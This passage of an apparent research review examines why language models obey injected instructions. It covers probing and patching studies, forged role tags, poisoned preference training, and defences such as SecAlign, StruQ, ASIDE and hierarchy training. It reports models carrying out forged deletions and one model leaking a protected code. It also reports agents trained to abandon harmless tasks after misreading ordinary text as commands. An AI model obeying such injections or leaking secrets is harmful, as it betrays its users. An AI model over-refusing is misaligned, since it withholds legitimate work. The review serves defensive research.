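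| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters as fragments | Role names in plain words | Loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 75% | 20% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 40% | 52% | 58 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71% | 11% | 0% | 60 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 26% | 31% | 59 points |

When attacks that steal data were included, the loss was 39 to 66 points on every model except Qwen3-8B. A model receives each token as a list of numbers called a vector, and much of the tag's effect comes from that one vector. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the reserved token's vector in Llama with that of the most similar ordinary token, the attack worked as well as before. The average of the fragments' vectors recovered only part of the effect. In all three pairs of models they compared, the version trained to follow instructions responded more strongly to the reserved token than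 the version without that training. They suggest that the model learns to treat reserved tokens as proof of a new turn because, in this training, they appear only where a speaker's turn really begins.

Qwen3-8B mostly worked out the false turn from the text. When the researchers prevented it from reasoning before acting, its loss from splitting grew from 8 points to 50.

A model driven to obey any instruction should obey regardless of how its software encoded a tag, so these results count against the values explanation for three of the families. They also don't show a model misreading its input, because a model that receives a real system tag cannot tell that an outsider wrote it. The fault lies with the software, as it did when a coding agent's software relabelled a stranger's text as the user's.

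They also limit the claim that style overrides tags. Ye and colleagues put user-like text inside a tool turn that was still open, whereas Zhan and colleagues closed the turn. A tag may strongly signal a new speaker but still be too weak, a few hundred words later, to keep the text from sounding like someone else.

### Changing hidden states to change the decision

Probes only read hidden states, so they can't show which ones affect obedience. To find out, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. They told it to act as a customer service agent for an invented company and sent it 300 messages, some ordinary and some telling it to abandon that role.

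The researchers took the runs in which the model resisted an attack and averaged the hidden state of the prompt's last token at a chosen layer. They then reran a case in which the model had complied with an attack, replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with the average, and let the model continue. If the model now resisted, they counted a flip. They repeated this at each layer and compared the results with those from patches made of random numbers with the same overall size.

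Patches in the first half of the network had almost no effect. The flip rate climbed steeply from layer 19 and reached 92% at layer 24. Four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same late rise. Yet a probe could tell attacks from ordinary messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the model registers an attack in its early layers, but that this information affects its response only in later ones.

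The model's early signal falls far short of knowledge that the attacker lacks authority. The probe only had to separate attacks from ordinary customer questions, and it could do so using the unusual phrases in attacks. When the researchers disguised the attacks by swapping letters for similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 caught 13% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. A probe at layer 1 also separated attacks from ordinary messages perfectly in Qwen3-4B before any instruction training, although that version complied with 65% of the attacks, against 28% for the trained version.

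The late rise also does not necessarily mean that the signal forms late. Replacing the output of either of layer 24's two main components alone flipped only 21% of runs, so most of the signal had built up in earlier layers and was passing through layer 24. Patches to the last token may fail in early layers because later layers can still copy the original information from the rest of the prompt, which the patch leaves unchanged.

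These attacks came in the user's turn, so the model was obeying a principal against the company's instructions. When Wen and colleagues placed attacks inside material that the model had supposedly retrieved, the average vector from resistant runs flipped at most 43.3% of cases, and a random vector flipped just as many. In a smaller test, the average vector from the user-turn attacks flipped 95.5%. They infer that the same late mechanism exists for indirect injection, and that the 300 topics in the larger set had blurred the average.

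That may be right, but the successful patch produced refusals. An agent that recognises a stranger's command in a web page should ignore it and finish the summary. The patch could have made the model more reluctant in general without giving it any information about the source. The method also did not work for real agents. In two sets of tool-using tasks, a probe detected the injected text perfectly from the first layer, but patching a single token worked no better than using random numbers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's highest flip rate was only 21%.

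### Whether the readable source is the one the model uses

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closer to measuring authority by keeping the command the same. Their prompts asked the model either to carry out a short command or to summarise a note containing it, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe to distinguish these two roles on prompts where quotation marks mostly accompanied one of them, then tested it on prompts with the opposite pattern, so a probe that relied on punctuation would fail. The probe's AUROC was about 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

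So these models do register whether a command is there to be obeyed or to be processed, at least when the user says which. The researchers next took the direction in the hidden state that separates the two roles, *d*, and patched along it alone:

*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*_donor − *h*) · *d*] *d*

In a two-dimensional example, if *h* = (1, 4), *h*_donor = (5, 2) and *d* = (1, 0), the patched state is (5, 4). The component along *d* comes from the donor, and the rest of *h* is unchanged.

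In Qwen, such patches switched the model's choice between a weather tool and a calculator in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, and never at layers 8 to 16. Patching everything except this direction switched the choice in at most 7% of cases. The pattern matches the late rise that Wen and colleagues found. But both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so they didn't differ in role, and a direction that encoded only role should have had little to transfer. This direction presumably carries other information that affects the choice of tool.

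Correcting the hidden states along the same role direction did little against real attacks. Injections still succeeded about 35% of the time in simulated workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Using a direction calculated from the difference between runs where the attack succeeded and runs where it failed lowered the rate to 21%. Directions that worked for one source of text, such as chat messages, mostly failed for another, such as stored memories. The model may encode a command's role in a form that researchers can read, while its response depends on something else.

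Conflicts between system and user messages show a similar gap. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which covers only these conflicts, reports probes that predict which side will win with 93% to 97% accuracy in three models. Equally accurate probes pointed in different directions, however, so accuracy alone doesn't identify the feature that determines the winner. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured how much each of two conflicting requirements pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards the first word of its response. The two pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system-user conflicts, against 16% of conflicts between a majority and a minority opinion. In those cases, the system's requirement won only 11% of the time, while the majority's won 72%. Llama seems to detect the conflict between system and user without having learned which should take priority.

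### A claim of recognition that its author withdrew

The most direct evidence for disregard would be a model saying that a command is forged and then carrying it out. In August 2026, the first version of a paper by the independent researcher Jun Wen Leong appeared to provide this evidence. An agent found a false record of authority to delete files in its memory and was instructed to check the record before acting. By the paper's count, GPT-4.1-mini detected the fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and issued the deletion command in 99.3%.

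Leong (2026) withdrew that reading in October in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The original count came from searching each response for telltale phrases such as "social engineering". The instruction itself used those phrases, and the model repeated them to deny them, for instance by writing that nothing indicated a fabricated claim. Leong repeated the experiment and saved every response. The phrase search matched all 150 of GPT-4.1-mini's responses, and the model issued the deletion command every time. Two other models judged the responses without knowing the aim. One found a single response that treated the claim as fabricated, and the other found none.

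A new run on ten models produced 509 deletions after an instruction to reflect. Both judges found doubt in only 25 of those responses, which contained 12 distinct texts. The results depended strongly on the instruction's wording. With one version, GPT-4.1-mini voiced doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in 6, never both in the same trial. With another, which ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it voiced no doubt and deleted every time. The question itself also prompted some of the doubt, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

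The remaining evidence is that the models mostly stop when they voice doubt and mostly act when they don't. Leong also found that all ten models would delete files at a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority, and six did so more often than for the forged record. That looks more like a weak rule about unverified text than deception by a false title. But the system message hadn't prohibited deletion, so obeying wasn't clearly wrong.

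In the same paper, probes identified the marked source of a text with at least 97.5% accuracy in four open-weight models. Leong planned a stricter test that would stop if the probe did too well at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. The probe did, so the test stopped. The probe could also perfectly separate two phrasings that named the same source, so it may have been detecting the wording rather than the source. Ye and colleagues guarded against this problem by training on identical passages, but a probe trained to separate injected text from clean text is vulnerable to it.

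### Where the written reasoning goes wrong

The text that reasoning models write before they answer is another kind of evidence. Kariyappa and Suh used it to sort failures by their three stages: missing a relevant instruction, resolving a conflict wrongly, and reaching the right decision but not carrying it out. They tested conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. When a model broke the higher-ranking rule, they used another model to examine its reasoning and assign the failure to the first stage that went wrong.

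| Model | Conflicts over format and wording | Attempts to extract secrets or override protections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Few failures; more missed instructions as the conversation grows | Very few failures |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Wrong resolutions at first, then mostly missed instructions | Mostly wrong resolutions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More failures as the conversation grows | Mostly right decisions that it didn't carry out |

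In one case, a model reached the right decision but failed to carry it out. Its system message contained a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it. When the user asked for the system's instructions rewritten as pseudocode, the model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence. In all of these conflicts, the model gave in to its user, who is a principal. Even so, one model's type of failure changed as the conversation grew longer, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every case.

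A smaller test isolates the effect of conversation length. The system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange, but never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether the French answer had broken one, Gemma almost always answered correctly, at every length.

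The model could find and apply the rule when that was its only task, so its failure to apply it in the ordinary conversation is a failure of competence. The values explanation fits poorly, since eight unrelated exchanges shouldn't strengthen a drive to please the user. However, the question points the model towards the rule, so its good answers don't prove that it had noticed the conflict when it wrote in French.

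### Having the model check itself

Kariyappa and Suh used this difference to build two safeguards that need no training. In the first, while the main copy of the model is answering, a second copy reads the conversation and looks only for conflicts. If it finds one, the system discards the draft and the main copy starts again with a warning. In the second, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if the draft breaks a higher-ranking rule. The first safeguard added 17% to the typical response time, and the second added 48%.

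Checking the draft cut violations in the format conflicts by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Results on secrets were less consistent. Claude often refused a request while quoting the phrase it was protecting, and the check missed many of those refusals. On AgentDojo, the nearest test to a web-page attack, injections succeeded against Gemma only 3.69% of the time without a check, and either check reduced that to zero.

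When another model rewrote its attacks after each failure, checking the input reduced successes by 56% against Gemma and 45% against GPT-5.3, and by less against Claude. In nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, the check had explicitly warned the main copy of the model that the request conflicted with a higher rule, and the main copy broke the rule anyway. This is closer to disregard than anything in the withdrawn paper. The main copy may have made a slip like the one with the pseudocode, or it may have given the user's request more weight than the warning. Because the attacks came from the user's side, even the second explanation wouldn't show that the model is disposed to obey strangers.

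### Signals of exposure to an injection

The broadest measurements on agents reading hostile tool output come from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent went on to obey it. They tested eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system messages not used in training. Probes trained in English also worked on Chinese versions of the tasks and on attacks that a model had rewritten until the agent obeyed.

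This transfer to new attacks makes it unlikely that the probes had learned a short list of phrases. It also complicates the claim that models merely memorise attacks, although resistance might not transfer even if the internal signal does. The signal was already present before instruction training in both models the researchers checked, which again suggests that it comes from the oddness of the text rather than from anything the models were taught about principals.

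Dong and colleagues describe a "knowledge-action gap" between this signal and what the agent does. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report figures from that work in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Among 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and the probe had flagged it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47.0%. In another 30.9% it didn't mention the risk. The first figure is far higher than Leong's 25 in 509, but the denominators differ, and taking no defensive action may include more than obeying the attacker. Leong's experience is also a reason to have people check those labels.

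A reminder closed most of the gap. When the probe fired, the researchers inserted a short passage about the risk of injection at the start of the model's reasoning. On a difficult set of tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A reminder probably wouldn't have overcome a strong drive to obey strangers. The result doesn't show whether the passage supplied a missing rule or prompted the model to use one it already had.

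### Different stages, and one real disagreement

Ye and colleagues describe models that mistake a stranger's text for the user's, while Dong and colleagues describe models that detect an injection but may still obey it. Both can be true of one model, because "this text looks like an attack" and "this text comes from my user" are separate judgements. Gupta and Tembey found some evidence that these judgements diverge. They tested five kinds of internal signal on the same 2,000 attacks per model, using AUROC to measure how well each signal distinguished attacks from harmless text, and scored failed and successful attacks separately.

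| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B: failed attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B: failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Readout of concepts related to attacks | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Role probe | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
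| Exposure probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first two signals were stronger when the attack failed, which makes sense if the model can reject attacks it recognises. Attention and role confusion were stronger when the attack worked. The exposure probe doesn't fit this division, since it looks for the presence of an injection but was also stronger when the attack worked. The role probe here also measured resemblance to system text, not user text. And the researchers had rewritten 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma to present the instruction as authoritative, which could by itself raise the role probe's score.

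Taken with the other experiments, this favours a sequence of steps that can fail separately, and the explanations attach to different steps.

| Step | Failure | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels each piece of text | An outsider's tag reaches the model as a real one | None of the three, since the fault is outside the model |
| The model registers that a text looks like an attack | It misses a disguised attack | Competence |
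| It works out who is speaking | It takes familiar-sounding text for its user's or its own | Principal: doesn't recognise the speaker |
| It finds the relevant rule | It overlooks a rule from much earlier | Competence |
| It decides which instruction wins | It ranks the sources wrongly | Principal: doesn't know the rule; values, if it knows the rule and doesn't care |
| It acts on the decision | It reasons correctly and then breaks the rule | Competence, unless a pull to comply overrode the decision |

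The third step remains disputed. Ye and colleagues hold that the model retains little information about a text's true source, so resistance must come from recognising attacks. Yu and colleagues could tell from hidden states whether a command was meant to be obeyed, with no clue from punctuation or layout. But in their prompts the user explicitly stated the command's role, and the style of the text did not contradict it. Neither team tested the most important case, in which a user asks for a summary, the tag correctly marks a page as tool output and the page sounds exactly like the user. If a probe could recover the true source there, and editing that signal changed what the agent did, the model would be disregarding a source it had correctly identified.

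## Training and design experiments that test each explanation by its remedy

Each explanation implies a different remedy: training new preferences for a failure of values, marking data more clearly for a failure of competence, and teaching the model whose instructions count for a failure to know its principal. Developers have tried all three, mainly to protect products, but their results also test the explanations. The most informative results are those on attacks unlike the ones in the training set.

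A successful remedy is still weak evidence for the explanation it tests, because most of these remedies change several things at once and fixing one fault can hide another. For example, a model that confuses the sources of its instructions will obey fewer injected ones if training makes it reluctant to obey anyone, even if it still confuses them.

### Training a preference for the user's task

In preference optimisation, developers show a model two answers to the same input and train it to make one more likely relative to the other. They normally use it to make models truthful or fair. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used it against injection. In its example, the input asks for a Python function that performs the task described in the data. The data asks for a test of whether a number is prime, then ends with an unrelated question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred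 answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

A program can build such pairs without human judges. It takes an example from an ordinary training set and pastes a second example's instruction into its data. The first example's answer becomes the preferred one, and the second's becomes the rejected one. Training then minimises

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

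Here *x* is the input, *y*₁ the preferred answer and *y*₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β*, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training leaves the Python function as likely as before but lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 30, the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05.

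Earlier defences trained models only on the right answer. A model has so many possible answers that making one more likely does little to suppress another. On Llama-7B, the older method lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

Nine-tenths of the training attacks were plain commands. The rest added a simple trick, text that makes the first task look finished. The hardest tests used programs that search for strings of characters that make a particular model obey. SecAlign training cut the success rate of the strongest of these attacks from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rate of handwritten attacks fell from more than half to zero, and the quality of ordinary answers didn't drop.

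The training adjusted less than 0.5% of the models' weights. Shah and colleagues consider a model already capable of a task if it needs only a little fine-tuning to do it, so this favours the values explanation over the competence one. The transfer to optimised attacks also fits a misgeneralised goal better than it fits Millière's shallow dispositions. The makers' ordinary preference training had not protected either model, so the relevant disposition seems to need its own training.

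But a model can learn something simpler from the pairs than loyalty to the user. The right instruction always came first and the wrong one came at the end of the data, as in the main tests. Wang and colleagues showed how readily models learn to go by position. The main test command only asked the model to print a harmless word, so it couldn't show whether the model weighed its user's interests. A later SecAlign model had learned to resist one form of attack without learning what its user had permitted. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, it sent replies that its user hadn't asked for even more readily than the ordinary version did.

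### Training the opposite preference

Reversing the preference pairs makes models more likely to obey injected instructions. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built examples by joining two unrelated prompts with a short passage telling the model to move on, and marked the answer to the second prompt as preferred. They added 100 of these examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. Their method, PoisonedAlign, could work in practice because developers collect training data from public sites and users' ratings, and an attacker can contribute to both.

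The researchers scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they did the injected task while leaving the original one undone, averaged over 49 combinations of tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 after clean training and 0.66 after poisoned training. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.37 and 0.70. Its general abilities hardly changed, with 63.4% against 63.6% on a test of broad knowledge and 76.6% against 75.3% on school mathematics. The poisoned examples used one style of attack, but they also made the model more vulnerable to four others. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary examples changed the score by only 0.01, so the effect didn't come from bad preference data in general.

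A looser score gives credit for the injected task even if the model also does the original one. On the first dataset, this score rose only from 0.55 for the clean model to 0.66 for the poisoned one. The clean model had often done both tasks, so most of the change in the stricter score came from the poisoned model dropping the user's task and following only the last instruction.

This shows that about a hundred examples can shift a model's disposition to obey while its measured capabilities stay the same. It doesn't prove that the model can still tell sources apart, because the benchmarks didn't test that. The poisoned prompts also had no tag between their two parts, so the model could reasonably have learned that a user who adds a second request wants that one answered, which is a belief about authority rather than a drive to comply. Poisoning shows how a bad disposition could arise, but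 not that ordinary training produces one.

### Separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) argues for what it calls structured queries, in which the instruction and the data reach the model as separate inputs. It uses the example of early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line as the caller's voice. A caller with a toy whistle of the right pitch could imitate the tone and make free calls, until telephone companies moved their signals to a separate channel.

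In their system, software puts reserved markers between the two parts and deletes any imitation markers from the data. The researchers then train a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Some training examples are ordinary, and others have an extra instruction in the data that the correct answer ignores. They start from a base model because they consider standard instruction tuning, which teaches models to act on instructions in their input, a "core contributor" to the problem. That diagnosis is closer to the values explanation than the talk of channels suggests.

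StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2% on Llama and Mistral models, with little or no loss of usefulness. On Llama, the success rate of attacks that another language model kept rewriting fell from 97% to 9%, but that of optimised strings fell only from 97% to 58%.

StruQ's result is hard to interpret as a test of the competence explanation, because StruQ both marks the data more clearly and trains the model to ignore commands in it. SecAlign helps separate the two effects. On base models, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues used the same kind of reserved markers as StruQ but trained with preference pairs, and optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often. If unclear markers had been the main problem, changing the training objective shouldn't have helped so much.

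### Giving data a different representation

Researchers call the vector that a model receives for each token its embedding. Normally a word gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, and the model has to work out the difference from the surrounding text. Segment embeddings, which Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, add a learned vector to the embedding of every data token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees:

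(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

For instance, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The rotation is fixed, so the only extra thing the model has to learn is what to do with rotated tokens.

The researchers trained three versions of each of six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of which contained attacks. The standard version had special markers and a written explanation of which part was data. The second had segment embeddings as well, and the third had the rotation. The table gives results for four of the models. The separation score is the one Zverev and others proposed earlier. Each attack was a harmless command hidden at the end of the data.

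| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: segment | Separation: rotated | Attacks obeyed: standard | Attacks obeyed: segment | Attacks obeyed: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |

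Rotation improved separation in every model. Averaged over all six, it cut the success rate of these attacks from 45.6% to 28.1%. For another set of attacks, hidden in emails, web text and tables, it cut the average success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. Segment embeddings made little difference on average.

A probe suggests why the two methods differ. With either method, the probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, it still did best with rotated tokens, but its accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about that of the standard version. In Wen and colleagues' patching experiments, only changes in the later layers affected obedience, so a label that fades before those layers may not affect it.

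Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation itself was responsible. They ran a trained ASIDE model on 1,000 examples with a command in the data, but left the embeddings of the command's tokens unrotated. The model carried out the command almost twice as often, although the text was the same.

This is better evidence for the competence explanation than StruQ is, because no training example penalised the model for obeying a stranger. A more conspicuous marking was enough to reduce obedience, as the competence explanation predicts. But better separation didn't reliably come with better resistance. With rotation, Llama 3.1 8B had a separation score of 83.1% and still obeyed 41.3% of the attacks in the table's test, whereas Qwen3 8B scored lower and obeyed 8.1%. Some of that difference may be noise, since the standard Qwen3 model's results varied widely between runs. Still, something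 other than poor separation must have contributed to Llama's obedience.

The loss of usefulness was mostly small. The exception was Mistral 7B, which carried out extra commands in its real instructions only 25.3% of the time, down from 45.0%, though its general answers didn't get worse. The method also needs software that can identify which text is data, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models. Larger models with more training may already track sources well enough to gain less from it.

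### Teaching the ranking of sources

In their 2024 hierarchy training, Wallace and colleagues mixed lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow with conflicting ones that it should ignore. When Wang and colleagues imitated this training, GPT-3.5 mostly learned to refuse. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists this kind of shortcut among the difficulties of such training. Another difficulty is that a model may fail because an instruction is too complicated, not because it misunderstands the ranking. A third is that a model can make mistakes when grading how another model handles a subtle conflict.

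*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's response, a training set of deliberately easy tasks. In each task, a higher-ranked message sets a simple requirement, such as answering only yes or no, or never revealing a certain number. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the trained model break the requirement, tests it, sees the grade and revises it. A short program checks whether the final reply meets the requirement, and the trained model is rewarded only if it does. To discourage blanket refusal, some tasks involve requests that only look forbidden. In one, the system message gives a password and explains that it isn't confidential, so refusing to share it counts as a failure.

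The paper defines the correct behaviour by starting with the set of all possible replies and letting each source, from the most trusted down, narrow it:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

*C*ᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy source *i*'s instructions, and *B*ᵢ is the set still allowed after taking those instructions into account. Suppose the system message permits only "Yes" or "No". If the user asks for a poem, no permitted reply is a poem, so the request has no effect. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer "No", one permitted reply fits, so the rule requires the model to give it. The formula therefore gives tool output the lowest priority, whereas the Model Spec gives it no authority. An injected command to send a file in addition to writing a summary might not conflict with anything the user said, so a model has to learn more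 than the formula states to resist it.

The trained version of GPT-5 Mini apparently did.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After IH-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Resists OpenAI's own fixed set of injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resists injections and related conflicts in CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Behaves unsafely on sensitive requests, given written safety rules | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Fails against people who revise their attacks | 36.2% of tasks | 11.7% of tasks |
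| Beats the older model o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The training tasks involved passwords, banned words and output formats. OpenAI's injections tried to make an agent send malicious emails and take other harmful actions, and the safety rules covered matters such as harassment and personal data. Guo and colleagues think the safety results improved because a dangerous request conflicts with a rule in a higher-ranked message, so the model can treat it like any other conflict. One would expect such wide transfer from a model that hadn't known the rule and then learned it, but a misgeneralised goal also predicts it. The result therefore doesn't separate the principal explanation from that version of the values explanation, though it does count against the idea that training only adds reactions to familiar prompts.

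The evidence on injection is weaker than the jump from 44% to 100% suggests, because OpenAI drew its injections from a fixed list. The 127 paid remote workers who revised their attacks targeted tasks like those in the training set, not an agent reading web pages. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

OpenAI writes that unsafe replies, leaked secrets and injections share "the same root cause", which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction, but that is the failure all three explanations are meant to explain. The same training method can also fit more than one explanation. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to rank sources, using preference pairs much like SecAlign's. It takes two conflicting instructions for processing a text and runs a program for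 each to produce the two answers.

### Reasoning about each instruction

Knowing a ranking doesn't help a model that fails to notice a conflict. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to write out an analysis before answering. The model first lists every instruction in its context without judging any of them. It then decides whether each one violates the system message and explains why. Finally, it chooses which to follow. The training set included examples without injected commands so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The injected commands in the other examples ranged from obviously irrelevant to closely related to the application's real purpose.

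The researchers also trained the same models without the written analysis. The table gives the average share of attacks each version resisted when a command in outside data tried to divert the model from its task. The second column covers an attack in which the text shifts gradually from its own subject to the attacker's command.

| Version | All ten attacks | Gradual change of subject |
|---|---|---|
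| No defence | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Trained without the analysis | 60.1% | 15.1% |
| Segment embeddings | 72.9% | 21.4% |
| Later version of SecAlign | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| Trained with the analysis | 93.4% | 87.7% |

Segment embeddings did much better here than in Zverev and colleagues' tests. The training data here included injected commands, so examples of attacks may account for much of the gain.

The most useful comparison for diagnosis is between the second and last rows. Training without the analysis helped a good deal overall but hardly at all against the gradual attack. Both versions learned to give suitable answers despite injected commands, so the one with the analysis had no obvious extra incentive to ignore strangers. The difference is therefore evidence against the values explanation. Listing the instructions may keep the model from losing track of one, which would favour competence.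 Alternatively, judging each instruction against the system message may make the model apply a rule it had neglected. The researchers didn't test those stages separately.

The model remained as useful, but it is slower because it has to write the analysis every time. The test also has a conceptual weakness, because an instruction can fit the system message and still come from someone with no right to give it. For example, forwarding a message is well within the job of an assistant that handles a company's email, even when the request comes from a stranger.

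### Why more attacks can make a worse defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same models on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and collected 7,132.

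The researchers retrained the models on each collection, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, or by training the agent to imitate its own behaviour on clean pages. They then attacked the agents in three ways that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column covers attacks from the researchers' own tool.

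| Model and method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference is only one or two tasks. Even the gap of 19 against 11 could be luck, since one that large would turn up about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good and the runs independent. As Zorz notes, the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. The comparison is between two retrained agents, so it doesn't show that retraining made either of them worse.

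He and colleagues blame repetition. An automated attacker that finds a working strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, gets rewarded for using it again on the next task. Both tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by how predictable the text is. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the resulting attacks therefore sees thousands of versions of a few strategies.

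To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then broke the descriptions into a small set of recurring strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained attacks of an unseen type. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the early rounds. PIPETTE rewards only attacks that work, and gives larger rewards to those that the known strategies explain less well. Its score reached about 0.60.

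PIPETTE's collection on Qwen3-4B was also the largest of the three, at 8,299 attacks, and it gave the strongest defence, so more attacks are not harmful in themselves. The pattern matches Langosco and colleagues' coin game, where only the right kind of variety helped, and fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models memorise attacks instead of perceiving roles.

The same study tested gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. An attacker that rewrote its text up to 248 times per task hijacked the model on 37 of the 40 tasks. After PIPETTE's full training, the attacker succeeded on 4. Hierarchy training had evidently not given this model a rule it could apply to whatever it read, though the newer IH-Challenge training might do better.

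### What distrust costs

An agent can defeat every injection by stopping work whenever a page contains an imperative sentence, and some training pushes models towards doing so. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's task completion on clean pages fell from 40.2% to 15.5%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. He et al. suggest that the agents had learned to give up when harmless text sounded like a command. Reinforcement learning usually reduced completion less, but its reward gives the same score of zero to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one that ignores the attacker but abandons the user's task.

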